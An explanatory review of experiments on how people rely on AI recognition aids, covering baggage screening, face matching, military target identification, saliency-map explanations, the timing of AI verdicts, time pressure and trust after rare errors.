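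Huegli and colleagues suggest that miscues may make screeners stop searching. But the groups spent about equally long on bags with guns and knives, which fits the worked example better. Screeners may have searched for as long as before but spent more of that time on the marked object. They could still have stopped early on a few bags without changing the typical response time, so eye tracking would be needed to settle the question.

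A single miscue may have lowered the chance of finding a knife by more than 8 points, because the published averages combine miscued and unmarked knives. Half of the knives in the miscue-only group were on miscued images, compared with a quarter in the group with both errors. If the whole drop occurred on those images, a miscue lowered the chance of finding a knife by about 16 points in the first group and 32 in the second. Huegli and colleagues suggest a possible reason for the difference. In the miscue-only group, a wrong alarm always meant that the bag held a gun or knife somewhere else, so screeners may have learned to keep looking. In the other group, as at a real checkpoint, a bag with a wrong alarm might hold no gun or knife at all.

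Real miscues would be much rarer than these. The simulated detector raised false alarms on about 7% of images without a bomb. If it did the same on bags with knives, and each miscue reduced detection by the amount just estimated, knife detection would fall by only one or two points overall. However, Huegli and colleagues expect each miscue to do more harm in real work because threats are so rare there.

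The scoring also matters, because screeners had to click on the knife itself to get credit for finding it. A screener who rejected the bag because of the harmless marked object was counted as missing the knife, although a checkpoint would have sent that bag to a second search. This is one argument for the procedure that Huegli and colleagues recommend, in which screeners send every flagged bag to a second search but still inspect the image for other threats. Under that rule, a miscue can help if it leads someone to open a bag that contains a knife, but a test for explosive traces alone would not find the knife.

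Screeners recognised most of the miscues as wrong alarms, and their trust in the detector was about equally low in every group. An airport that only asked its screeners how much they trusted the detector would not have learned that miscues made them miss knives.

Newer systems mark knives and guns as well as explosives. CASRA ran an eye-tracking experiment on these systems, announced in 2025, to find out how much a correct mark improves detection, whether detection suffers when the system misses a threat, and whether screeners focus less when they have the system. The announcement gave no results, but the eye-tracking measurements should help distinguish a screener who never looked at a knife from one who looked at it and failed to recognise it.

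### Softer highlighting

Soft highlighting marks a region with a blurred glow instead of a hard-edged box. This less conspicuous mark might guide people without taking over their search. *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* reports that in Kneusel and Mozer's (2017) first experiments, people consistently searched better with soft highlighting than with hard highlighting.

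In the 2022 paper, US Army researchers tested both kinds of mark in a moving scene. They analysed data from 40 male soldiers, who judged in virtual reality whether an approaching figure was a friend or an enemy while watching nearby windows for a civilian. Gardony and colleagues used much the same task in their later threat-estimate experiment. Each soldier did the task with a yellow box around the figure, with a yellow glow and with no mark. The researchers also marked some civilians to imitate false alarms.

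Neither mark noticeably changed the error rate or helped soldiers notice the figure sooner. With the box, soldiers let the figure come two or three metres closer before deciding than with the glow or no mark. With the glow, soldiers were more frustrated than with no mark, and they spent more time looking at the surroundings. Several reported eye discomfort, which the researchers think may have come from flicker in how they drew the glow. A smoother glow might have worked better.

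Soldiers noticed the civilian in the window about 88% of the time, and the marks did not reliably reduce that rate. With the glow, however, soldiers reported 90% of the civilians who appeared after a set delay, but only 81% of those programmed to appear while the soldier was looking at the approaching figure. A soft mark may therefore also take attention away from other things, although the researchers call this finding tentative.

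The experiment does not contradict Kneusel and Mozer's result, because it required much less searching. The figure always came from one of four places, and the civilian appeared in one of four windows on about 80% of trials. The marks also did not show whether the figure was a friend or an enemy, so they could not directly help people decide which it was.

### Heat maps and similar past cases

A box shows which object the system flagged, and other displays are meant to show why. *Impact of EXplainable AI on Trust Evolution with AI Error Severity* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared two such explanations in simulated baggage screening. One was a saliency map, a heat map of the parts of the image that most influenced the output. The other showed two objects of the same type from the system's training images, such as two knives when the system reported a knife.

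The researchers produced the heat maps with a method called class activation mapping. In its basic form, a neural network measures how strongly each of many visual features appears at each position in the image. It then multiplies each measurement by the weight that the feature has for a label such as "knife":

heat(x, y) = Σₖ weightₖ × featureₖ(x, y)

The heat values across the whole image add up to the network's score for "knife", so a hot area raised that score, whether or not it contains a knife.

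The 280 participants were members of the US public, recruited online. Each judged 39 bags with the system's help. The system was right on the first 12, wrong on the next three and right on the last 24. For some people the three errors were all false alarms, and for others they were all misses, which would be more serious at an airport. After seeing the output, participants could open the bag to check what was inside, but this took ten seconds.

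When the system made its three errors, people who were shown similar cases agreed with it more often than people who were shown heat maps, and their odds of being correct were about a quarter as high. The two groups were about equally accurate on the bags where the system was right.

Wang and colleagues suggest that similar cases gave people false confidence, while heat maps helped them see where the system had gone wrong. False confidence is a plausible explanation because the examples always came from the category the system had named. Two pictures of real knives show what a knife looks like, but not which harmless objects look similar. Wang and colleagues note that earlier studies that showed examples from several categories found benefits. Adding harmless lookalikes to the display would be a good way to test this explanation.

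The evidence that heat maps help is weaker. Among people who received an explanation with every bag, neither kind of explanation made decisions reliably more accurate than no explanation. The comparison of the two groups when the system was wrong also combines false alarms with misses, but heat maps appeared only with false alarms. When the system missed a threat, it had no object to explain, so both groups read a sentence saying it had found nothing. The difference between the groups therefore may not come entirely from the heat maps.

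These errors were also easy to catch, because the researchers deliberately chose bags that untrained people could judge for themselves. Only one of the original 281 participants agreed with the system on all three errors, and the researchers excluded that person for apparent inattention. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about errors that are hard for people to see, where reviewers most need help.

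*Do Saliency-Based Explainable AI Methods Help Us Understand AI's Decisions?* also found that, for software that locates objects in an image, adding a heat map to the output did not improve people's understanding of the software's behaviour. Seeing the output itself did improve it, particularly their understanding of false alarms. People already looked at the features the software used. The heat maps also did not help them distinguish the objects the software would miss from those it would find. Earlier research had found that heat maps improved understanding of software that classifies a whole image. The findings may differ because a label for a whole image does not show where the object is, whereas software that locates objects already draws a box around each one it finds.

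### Which errors damage trust

In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, people lost more trust in a system that raised false alarms than in one that missed threats, even though missed threats are the more serious error. Those whose system had missed threats rated it as less harmful and as having more integrity, and they agreed with it slightly more often afterwards. The two groups' decisions were about equally accurate.

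A false alarm may be more noticeable because it is a specific claim that turns out to be wrong. During the errors, the odds of opening the bag were also about 3.4 times as high for people who got false alarms as for people who got misses. But the two kinds of error came with different explanations, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of severity from that of seeing a picture instead of a sentence.

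Changing how people received explanations also affected their trust in the system, but did not reliably affect their accuracy. People who saw an explanation only when they asked for one trusted the system more, and rated it as more dependable, than people who saw one with every bag. A designer who went by these ratings would choose explanations on request, but the accuracy results give no reason to prefer them.

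### A richer screen for airport officers

Salehi, Ba and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern among US airport security officers in *Evaluating Trustworthiness of AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*. They built Facewise, a simulated identity check in which officers compared a traveller's document photograph with another supposedly taken at the airport. Officers first gave their own answer, then saw whether the software judged the faces to be the same person, and could change their answer.

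The researchers designed two versions around a checklist for trustworthy AI based on US intelligence standards. The simple version showed only the software's decision. The richer version added the software's confidence, warnings about uncertain results and checks on whether the document was valid. Officers could also open a page with details of the training data and highlighted features that had influenced the decision. The table gives the results for 146 officers, half using each version.

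| | Simple version | Richer version |
|---|---|---|
| Trust out of 7, first questionnaire | 4.18 | 4.62 |
| Trust out of 7, second questionnaire | 4.00 | 4.26 |
| Average response time | 11.3 seconds | 13.3 seconds |
| Correct decisions | 75% | 77% |

The richer version reliably raised trust on the first questionnaire but not on the second. Officers also considered it less risky and more beneficial. They took two seconds longer with it, and their small gain in accuracy could have been due to chance. The published averages imply a 95% range for the change in accuracy from a loss of about half a point to a gain of about 4.5 points, so a modest benefit remains possible.

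Half of the 80 face pairs were easy and half were difficult, and many of the difficult pairs showed siblings. The software was right on more than 95% of the easy pairs but only about 60% of the difficult ones, which is roughly 78% overall. Officers using either version were therefore no more accurate than the software. The higher trust may have been misplaced on the difficult pairs, but Salehi and colleagues did not test whether officers' trust matched the software's reliability.

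The experiment does not isolate the effect of explanations, because it changed many parts of the screen at once. Officers also had to click to see the highlighted facial features. If few of them did, the results would be weak evidence of whether the highlights help. To find out, researchers would have to show the highlights to everyone in one group and leave the rest of the screen unchanged.

### Teaching screeners how the system works

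Another approach is to explain the system before people use it. In *Knowledge, mental models, and trust regarding AI for baggage screening*, Staufer, Schwaninger and Sterchi (2025) gave 33 screeners either basic or detailed information about a system that automatically detects prohibited items. They tested the screeners' knowledge of the system and then asked them to explain examples of its correct and incorrect suggestions.

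Screeners who received the detailed information scored higher on the knowledge test, but they were no better at explaining the examples and did not trust the system more. Knowing facts about a system may not be enough to recognise how it fails on a particular image. This is consistent with the 2020 experiment by Chavaillaz and colleagues, in which students who learned why false alarms happen did not get better at finding weapons.

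However, the experiment had only about 16 people in each group, so it could reliably detect only very large differences, of about one standard deviation. It does not rule out a useful benefit from detailed information. Staufer and colleagues suggest discussing examples of the system's decisions or letting screeners practise with it. Practice with feedback seems more promising, because screeners see what the system's errors look like in the images they have to judge.

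Among screeners who received detailed information, those who enjoyed working with technology trusted the system more. Staufer and colleagues take this as a sign that detailed information could raise trust in some people and lower it in others. That is possible, but these screeners may have trusted the system more from the start. A correlation in such a small group cannot show that the information changed their trust.

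### Reasons that people can check

Explanations had a clearer benefit in a planning task. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, 131 students chose the better of two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions. They compared travel time, fuel use and the risk of discovery, and adjusted these figures for conditions shown on a map, such as rain. A decision aid recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. Students had up to 25 seconds to decide, then learned whether they and the aid had been right.

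Half of the missions used the basic display, which showed the aid's weights. The other half used the fuller display, which also showed which vehicle the aid rated better on each factor and how it had adjusted the figures for the conditions.

| | Basic display | Display with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| All decisions correct (calculated) | 82.5% | 86.5% |
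| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.81 | 2.15 |
| Time per correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Trust out of 5 | 2.4 | 2.6 |

(One table in the paper lists the two acceptance rates the wrong way round. The figures here follow its more detailed results.)

The reasons helped students make about four more correct decisions per 100 missions. Nearly all of the gain came from accepting right advice more often, so the reasons reduced underreliance but hardly changed overreliance. Students still followed more than a quarter of the wrong advice. They became better at telling right advice from wrong, but they also became more willing to agree, which cancelled most of the benefit on wrong advice.

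About half of the students also saw whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They had learned that these labels meant 90% and 60% confidence, and the labels matched how often the aid was right. When the aid was somewhat confident, students rejected more of its advice, whether it was right or wrong. Showing confidence did not improve their overall sensitivity, nor did it in most of the recognition experiments with numeric displays.

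The confidence labels contained enough information to help, so the failure was in how students used them. On practice missions without the aid, students were right about 83% of the time. If they had accepted all the highly confident advice and decided the other missions themselves with the same accuracy, they would have been right on about 86% or 87% of missions, which is as good as they did with the reasons.

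The reasons were useful for checking because they referred to facts that students could see. If rain increased a vehicle's fuel use, the map showed by how much. The rain symbol was missing from the calculation when the aid overlooked the rain, and the number in the calculation did not match the one on the map when the aid misjudged the effect.

Every piece of wrong advice came with at least one such mistake. So did 10% of the right advice, but those mistakes were too small to change which vehicle was better. A student who found every mistake and rejected the advice each time would therefore have been right on 92.5% of missions. This is six percentage points higher than the students' actual score, so they must have overlooked some mistakes or failed to work out what followed from them.

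The display also did much of the students' arithmetic, and they decided about a second faster with it. Some of the improvement may have come from this saved effort rather than from checking the aid's reasoning. That would explain why students accepted more of the correct advice but did not reject more of the wrong advice.

A heat map often doesn't help the reviewer tell whether the system has identified an object correctly. If the system mistakes a hairdryer for a gun, the heat map will probably highlight the hairdryer, just as it would highlight a real gun. The reviewer can confirm that the highlighted area contains an object, but still has to decide what the object is. A heat map made by class activation mapping only shows how much each part of the image contributed to the network's score, so it adds no evidence beyond what the network already used.

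An explanation helps expose errors only if it tends to look different when the output is wrong. Suppose half of a system's alarms are correct, and the heat map highlights a single object on 95% of correct alarms and 90% of wrong ones, and an empty part of the bag on the rest. Seeing a single object highlighted should raise a reviewer's estimate that the alarm is correct from 50% to 51%. Seeing an empty area highlighted should lower it to 33%, which is a useful warning, but one that appears on only 10% of wrong alarms.

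A baggage system could make its alarms easier to check by naming the parts that triggered them. For a bomb, it could label what it identified as the battery, detonator and wires, and a trained screener could look for each one and reject the alarm if they were not there. Researchers would need to test whether screeners do this under time pressure or just accept the labels. The display would not help with a bomb that the system missed, because it would show no labels.

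## Does it matter when the output is shown and who decides first?

In face matching, changing when people see the system's verdict has affected the kinds of errors they make more than the number of errors. People were about equally accurate whether they saw the verdict with the faces, on request, or only after giving a different answer. In baggage screening, changing who decides had a clearer effect. Sending every bag with an explosives alarm to a second search found more explosives than letting screeners clear alarms on screen, but staff also had to search more harmless bags.

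### Four procedures

| Procedure | Steps | Errors that nobody checks |
|---|---|---|
| Output with the image | The reviewer sees both together and answers once | Those where the output swayed the reviewer, because no unaided answer exists to compare |
| Output after a first answer | The reviewer answers, sees the output, then keeps or changes the answer | Those that the reviewer and the system both make |
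| Output on a condition | The reviewer sees the output only on request, or only if the first answer contradicts it | On request, the reviewer's confident mistakes; after a contradiction, shared mistakes |
| Automated decision | The system settles some cases and passes the rest to a person | Any mistake in the cases the system settles |

When the system gives a plain verdict, the second procedure and the contradiction version of the third give reviewers the same information, because a reviewer who sees no verdict in the contradiction version can infer that the system agreed. The contradiction version removes only the chance to reconsider after an agreement, which people seldom use. In the drone experiment, participants reversed 1.2% of the answers that the robot agreed with.

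### Verdicts on request

*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) compares timing most directly. Its experiments are separate from the team's series on displayed percentages but again use the Facenet network, which was right on 92.5% of these pairs. The participants, who lived in Germany and took part online, knew that the network could be wrong, but not how often.

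In the first experiment, 80 people judged 160 pairs of faces. For half of the pairs, the verdict appeared beside the faces. For the other half, people had to press a key to see it, which they did 27% of the time.

Overall accuracy did not differ reliably between the two procedures. When the network was right, people did slightly worse if they had to ask for its verdict (p = .049), because they often went without help they needed. When it was wrong, they did slightly better if they had to ask, but that difference could be due to chance. People also agreed with the verdict more often when they had asked for it, probably because they asked when they were unsure. Showing the verdict only on request therefore does little to help a reviewer who is confidently wrong about two lookalikes, because they see no reason to ask.

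In the second experiment, 77 people always saw the verdict but had to ask for the similarity percentage. They asked for it on 12% of pairs when the verdict was right and 20% when it was wrong, so they doubted the network somewhat more when it was wrong. Their overall accuracy was still no better than when the percentage was always visible.

People were less accurate on the pairs where they asked for the percentage, and Kokje and colleagues conclude that the percentages were harmful. But people chose when to ask, and they probably asked about pairs they already found hard, so their lower accuracy doesn't show that the percentages did harm.

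### Verdicts after a disagreement

The third experiment tested the effect of deciding first more directly. Each of 86 people judged 40 pairs of faces without help and 40 with the verdict shown beside the faces. For another 40, they answered first, saw the verdict only if it contradicted their answer, and could then change that answer. Participants were told that a contradiction did not necessarily mean they were wrong. The results in the table are calculated from the published shares of each kind of answer.

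| | Verdict with the faces | Verdict after a contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| All final answers that were correct | 92.3% | 93.2% |
| Network wrong, person right | 72% | 62% |
| Network right, person wrong | 6.0% | 4.3% |

Both procedures were reliably better than no help, but overall accuracy did not differ reliably between them. With the contradiction procedure, people scored slightly above the network's 92.5%, though the difference could be due to chance. Their first answers in that block had been 88.3% correct.

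The second row is surprising because researchers often recommend that people judge first to protect against wrong outputs. The published percentages work out to 258 judgements in each block on pairs that the network got wrong. In the contradiction block, people's first answer was already wrong in 66 of these, so no verdict appeared. In another 31, they gave up a right answer after seeing the wrong verdict. That makes 97 errors, compared with 73 when the verdict was beside the faces from the start.

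When every pair counts, people made more errors on the network's wrong predictions if they answered first. The difference was statistically reliable, but its size is uncertain because each person saw only three such pairs per block. Kokje and colleagues nevertheless conclude that delaying advice reduces people's bias towards following it. They point out that people did better with the contradiction procedure once the 66 shared mistakes are left out. But this exclusion removes the pairs that people found hardest from one block and keeps similar pairs in the other.

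The verdict had more influence when it contradicted people's first answers, which both helped and hurt them. A contradiction prompted them to look at the pair again, and they used the second look fairly well. They changed 59% of their wrong first answers when the verdict was right, but only 16% of their right first answers when it was wrong.

### What people gain and lose by answering first

If reviewers answer before they see the system's output, it can't influence their first answer. Answering first also exposes disagreements, which are the only cases where the reviewer can improve on the system. But people may defend an answer once they have given it. In this experiment, they kept 41% of their wrong first answers even after seeing a correct verdict.

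The confidence ratings fit this reluctance. After each contradiction, people rated their confidence in their final answer from 1 to 7. They were more confident when they rejected a wrong verdict than when they made either kind of error. But when they accepted a right verdict, they were no more confident than when they ended up wrong. Kokje and colleagues collected these ratings only after contradictions, so the experiment cannot show whether answering first made people more or less confident than seeing the verdict with the faces.

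This resistance does more harm when the system is more accurate. In 1,000 pairs, this network's answers would differ from people's about 154 times and be right in 98 of those cases, or 64%, so people had good reason to look carefully before changing their answers. Suppose instead that a better network were right on 99% of pairs and people behaved the same way. Its answers would differ from theirs about 113 times and be right in 105 of those cases. If people kept 41% of their wrong answers, they would reject about 43 correct ones from the network, which would make only ten errors in total. Their final accuracy would be about 95%, four points below the network's.

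People might defer more to the better network, especially if they knew how accurate it was. But Kokje and colleagues expect that when software far outperforms people, the bigger problem will be people rejecting correct advice. They suggest delaying advice in high-risk work such as passport control, where they consider scepticism more valuable. Their results give only limited support for this, because more of the network's errors went uncorrected under the contradiction procedure.

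### Who decides about an explosives alarm

Countries differ in whether screeners may clear explosives alarms on screen, as CASRA's *Science & Security* (2019) noted. In two experiments with screeners from two international airports, Hättenschwiler and colleagues compared on-screen decisions, automatic second searches and screening without a detector (*Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*, 2018). Experienced screeners were already good at finding complete bombs, and the detector helped them only with bare explosives. Screeners with less than a year of experience found substantially more complete bombs and bare explosives with the detector.

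The automatic procedure gave the best detection of the three, and the researchers considered its slightly higher false alarm rate acceptable for an airport.

Sterchi (2019), in *Human factors in X-ray image inspection of passenger Baggage*, appears to describe the same evaluation, but reports that detection of bare explosives rose only when screeners could not overrule the alarm. The two accounts are compatible if the gain for experienced screeners came from the automatic procedure. That would also fit the 2020 finding that screeners often dismiss correct alarms on bare explosives.

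The laptop experiment by Huegli and colleagues allows a rough estimate of the extra searches. When screeners could clear alarms on screen, they rejected about 9% of harmless images with devices in trays and 4% with devices in bags. If every flagged image had gone to a search and screeners had treated the rest as they did, those figures would have been about 18% for trays and 13% for bags. The share of bombs found would have risen by 31 percentage points for trays and about 40 for bags.

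Under either procedure, screeners still have to look for guns, knives and missed explosives, and miscues can distract those who resolve alarms on screen.

An automated system can also clear images without anyone seeing them, as in Zhou's subway experiment. In the thousand-bag example, a screener would check only the 116 flagged bags, and both threats the system missed would pass without anyone looking at them. If flagged bags instead go straight to a search, a screener still looks at the other 884. Because these two kinds of automated decision carry opposite risks, an airport should say which outputs its staff may no longer overrule or inspect.

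### Warning people before they start

A simpler idea is to keep the procedure as it is and warn people that the AI makes mistakes. Vicente and Matute (2026) tested this in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, using a simulated medical classification task with an invented disease. Participants had no medical role and needed no medical knowledge. They looked at pictures of dark and light cells and said which colour was more common, since that determined whether the patient was ill.

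Participants who had an AI saw its recommendation beside each of 60 pictures. It was wrong on ten of them, all with the same 60/40 or 40/60 mix of colours. Participants then classified 25 more pictures without the AI. The table shows how often they misclassified the mix that the AI got wrong.

| Experiment and group | Errors with the AI on | Errors after it was off |
|---|---|---|
| 1: told that 20% of its advice was wrong | 13% | 7% |
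| 1: told that 80% of its advice was correct | 20% | 13% |
| 1: told neither | 29% | 19% |
| 2: general warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2: no warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3: general warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3: never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

In the first experiment, with 175 students, those told about the 20% error rate made reliably fewer errors than those told nothing, but only in the second half of the assisted phase. The group told the error rate and the group told the success rate did not differ reliably from each other, so the experiment does not show that the wording mattered, although Vicente and Matute recommend emphasising the error rate instead of the success rate.

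The general warning that AI systems are fallible and can be biased reduced errors in the second experiment (198 people), but did not reliably reduce them while the AI was on in the third (243 people). The third experiment was a planned repeat with an added control group, so its result is a good reason not to depend on a warning. Both groups with the AI did far worse on these pictures than people who never had it.

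In the third experiment, after the AI was turned off, unwarned people still made reliably more errors than people who had never used it, while warned people did not. Vicente and Matute take this as evidence that the warning protected people from learning the AI's mistake, but the warned and unwarned groups did not differ reliably from each other at this stage, which weakens that evidence.

The lasting errors also matter when people answer first, because a reviewer who has worked with a system for some time may have picked up its tendencies. Even an answer given before the output appears may then not be fully independent. The "match" verdicts in the experiment by Mueller and colleagues seem to have shifted people's unaided answers in a similar way.

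The warnings did not noticeably make people reject correct advice, but this task could hardly have revealed such an effect. People could classify nearly all the pictures correctly by themselves, so ignoring the AI did not hurt their accuracy. A message that encourages doubt could do much more harm to a screener who cannot recognise a bare explosive.

### What the procedures cost in time

A warning takes a few seconds once, but a second judgement adds time to every case that needs one. Suppose a reviewer takes ten seconds to compare two faces and another five to reconsider. Judging 1,000 pairs with the system's verdict already visible would take 167 minutes. Showing the verdict only when it contradicts the reviewer's answer would add 13 minutes, if they disagreed as often as in the third face experiment. Asking the reviewer to reconsider every pair would add 83 minutes, with little benefit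 if people rarely change an answer that the system agrees with.

When the system shows its verdict only on request, reviewers can see it by pressing a key, but those under pressure might ask less often to save time. They would then miss more of the system's help on pairs it gets right.

When decisions are automated, much of the time they take shifts from the screener to other staff. Clearing images without review saves the screener time, but sending every flagged bag to a search adds work at the search table. Sterchi simulated the flow of bags through a checkpoint and found that it processed fewer bags as the detector's false alarm rate rose. Faster ways of resolving alarms and screeners who raised few false alarms themselves each made up some of the loss.

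## Do the findings hold for professionals, rare threats and real consequences?

Professionals make the same kinds of mistakes with recognition systems as volunteers do, although people who are better at the task need less help and seem to resist bad advice more often. A bigger problem for the laboratory results is that the system makes an error every few minutes in an experiment, while staff at a passport desk may go months without meeting one. Participants also rarely had anything serious to lose.

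### Screeners, students and face-matching staff

Much of the evidence on baggage screening comes from working screeners, who dismissed correct alarms for bombs in laptops and missed more knives after miscues. To see how experience affects performance, researchers have to give professionals and novices the same system.

*Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, a 2019 experiment by Chavaillaz and colleagues, tested 30 certified screeners and 31 students, who searched 265 greyscale X-ray images for guns and knives. Half of each group had a system that was right 75% of the time. It never missed a weapon, but it raised false alarms and sometimes marked the wrong object. Participants knew only that it might fail.

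Students found weapons more accurately with the system than without it, while screeners did equally well either way. The difference between the two groups' gains fell just short of statistical significance, and each condition had only 15 people. Guns and knives are also easy for trained screeners to spot. In the 2018 evaluation of explosives detectors, experienced screeners benefited when the target was a bare explosive, so they can do without help only on targets they have learned to recognize.

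Screeners agreed with the system more often than students did, although the two groups' trust ratings did not differ reliably. Chavaillaz and colleagues suggest that screeners were better at judging the system's reliability. But skill alone could also explain this, because a person who spots most weapons will agree with most correct alarms without looking at them. The table compares the published rates with the rates expected if people had ignored the system, given each group's average sensitivity and criterion. The expected rates assume that the system was wrong on a quarter of the images, split evenly between false alarms and miscues.

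| | Screeners | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Answered "not OK" after an alarm | 76% | 58% |
| Expected if they ignored the system | 66% | 49% |
| Answered "OK" after no alarm | 96% | 88% |
| Expected if they ignored the system | 93% | 87% |

After an alarm, the groups differed by 18 points, but they would have differed by about 17 even if nobody had used the system. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that screeners deferred more. Three of the 15 screeners who could use the system left it switched off throughout.

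In a face-matching study, Ng compared novices with professionals, who included police investigators, facial reviewers (who make many quick decisions) and facial examiners (who make slower forensic comparisons). Both groups became less accurate on pairs of faces where the AI's advice was wrong, even though they trusted the AI less on those pairs.

A job title is a weak guide to skill with faces. Ng cites a 2014 study in which passport officers' years of service did not predict their accuracy, and other work in which forensic examiners had only a slight advantage over students. An agency that wants reviewers who can correct its software would do better to test candidates than to select them by experience.

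### Cadets and civilians judge aircraft

The military comparison began with a survey of the public, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). In it, 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, completed the aircraft task that cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point later did. The adults practised on five pictures with feedback, then judged five easier and five harder ones.

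The researchers described the adviser, which was either an AI or a human analyst, as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still being tested and trained. The advice was right or wrong at random under both descriptions, so the adviser described as extensively tested was no more accurate than the other.

The favourable description made people only about two percentage points more likely to switch, though the effect was larger among those who were good at the task. People with a perfect practice score switched about 20% of the time when the AI was described as well tested and 16% when it was described as still in testing, while those who got every practice picture wrong switched about equally often in both cases.

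Horowitz and Kahn also found that switching after AI advice was most common among people with a moderate background in AI, at 25%, compared with 20% among those with the least background and 16% among those with the most. They interpret this as a form of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand. But their measure counts switches to right and wrong answers alike, so it can't show whether the people who switched most often relied on the advice too much. Participants had also averaged only 53% in practice on a choice between two answers, which is close to guessing, so they had good reason to listen to an adviser.

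Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. On the easier pictures, after adjustment for practice scores, sex, age and attitudes to AI, cadets switched to an estimated 8% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 18% for the comparison group.

Cadets had scored 77% in practice, against 52% for the public. Their resistance is more impressive in one respect, because wrong advice contradicts people more often when they are usually right, giving them more chances to give in. The gap in scores also suggests a simple explanation for the result: cadets could see the answer and many of the others could not. Adjusting for practice scores removes only part of this difference, since five pictures measure skill very roughly.

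The cadets also switched almost twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, while the description made almost no difference to the young civilians. (The paper reports two sets of overall switching rates, one about double the other, but cadets switched less than civilians in both.) It is sensible for an officer to consider how well an adviser has been tested, but in this experiment the description carried no information about accuracy.

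The published figures do not support Kahn and colleagues' conclusion that cadets and civilians both rejected right advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice, and that cadets did no better than civilians. Kahn and colleagues classify about 45% of all AI-advised answers in each group as rejections of right advice. Only about half of the advice was right, so for that to be true, people would have had to reject roughly nine in ten correct recommendations. The count appears to include everyone who already agreed with the AI and so had nothing to change.

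Military education may have helped the cadets, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove it did. The public survey dates from 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and covers nine countries instead of one. Cadets were also more likely to be men and to study science or engineering, and were less inclined to believe that AI is more accurate than people. They are still students, and an officer with years of experience with one system might trust it more or less than they do.

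### Two seconds to look

A passport officer with a queue has less time to compare faces than a volunteer at home. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people in the United States 78 pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds each. After the faces disappeared, participants gave an answer, saw a simulated system's answer, which they knew was right 92.3% of the time, and then answered again from memory.

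| Viewing time | Correct with the system | Answers changed | Right answers lost after a wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 77.6% | 17.7% | 44% |
| 5 seconds | 79.3% | 17.0% | 45% |
| 10 seconds | 79.8% | 14.8% | 31% |

The system helped most when people had only two seconds. With its help, people reached nearly the same accuracy in all three conditions, well below the system's own accuracy. They changed more answers under time pressure partly because their first answers were worse, so the system's answers differed from theirs more often. As with the masked faces, it makes sense to rely more on a good system when you can see less.

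In the last column, people also gave up more right answers when they had less time, but the difference was not statistically significant. Each viewing time included only two wrong verdicts, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. An earlier version with easier faces showed a similar pattern, also without significant differences.

Together, the published figures imply that people corrected about half of their wrong answers when the system was right, and gave up about 40% of their right answers when it was wrong. They could hardly tell good corrections from bad ones, and relied instead on how confident they were in their own answers. They changed 30% of their guesses and 7% of the answers they had called definite when the system was right, and 33% and 7% when it was wrong.

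The time pressure applied only to viewing the faces. Participants could take as long as they liked to answer, but they could not look again, which is the most useful thing to do after a disagreement. An officer can look again, but must also question the traveller and inspect the document in front of a queue. Hua and colleagues cite target times of 40 to 70 seconds per passenger for all of this. To imitate these conditions, an experiment would have to let people look again but penalise them for every extra second.

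### One error in a hundred working days

Suppose that one traveller in 1,000 at a passport desk is an impostor and that the software wrongly accepts 2% of impostors. It would then give a wrong "same person" verdict once in 50,000 travellers. An officer who sees 500 travellers a day would see one about every 100 working days. Participants in the time-pressure experiment saw a wrong verdict, whether "same person" or "different people", once every 13 pairs, and they had been told to expect it.

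This difference changes what even a reviewer who never gets bored should do. In the experiment, 12 of every 13 "same" verdicts were right, so a reviewer who wants the most correct answers should overrule one only when what they see is at least 12 times as likely with two different people as with one. With a d′ of 1.5, they would catch about 18% of the wrong matches. At the desk, the threshold would be about 50,000 times as likely, and the same reviewer would catch practically none.

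To offset this and justify the experimental catch rate at the desk, the border agency would have to treat accepting one impostor as about 4,200 times as bad as questioning one genuine traveller. The agency may well hold that view, but the officer would also have to hold it all day, even though nearly every suspicion would turn out to be mistaken.

Chavaillaz and colleagues put a weapon in half of their bags, arguing that prevalence changes people's criterion and not their sensitivity. Even if that is true, the criterion affects how many weapons get through. At the screeners' average sensitivity of 2.31 and criterion of 0.30, a screener would find 80% of weapons. If rarity moved the criterion to 1.0, the same screener would find 56%.

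Experience does not seem to prevent this. Ng cites a 2021 study by Weatherford and colleagues in which reviewers with at least a year of experience checking identity cards were as likely as other people to miss mismatches when they were rare. Even the 10% mismatch rate in Mueller and colleagues' study is a hundred times the rate in this example.

A long run of correct outputs can also make people less attentive. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review of earlier research in which people followed more errors from systems that were constantly accurate than from systems whose accuracy varied. So although better software makes fewer errors, each one may be harder to catch. Just as some airports insert simulated threats, a passport service could add known lookalike pairs with a false "same" verdict and tell officers immediately whether they caught the error. Officers would then see a few errors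 a week instead of a few a year, though none of these studies tested this approach.

### A serious error in a story

In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) tested how people respond to a rare AI error. They asked 364 people to imagine being either military operators or moderators protecting children on social media. Participants saw 14 images with an AI's label, said whether they agreed, and learned the right answer each time. For most groups, the AI raised one false alarm, either severe or minor, at the beginning, at the end or at a random point.

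People trusted the AI least when the severe error came last, rating it 2.7 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.0 when the severe error came first and 3.3 when a minor error came last. The AI was equally accurate in all three cases, so the order of events alone changed trust by about a quarter of a point. If an organisation surveys its staff about a system the day after a bad error, their answers may reflect that error more than the system's overall performance.

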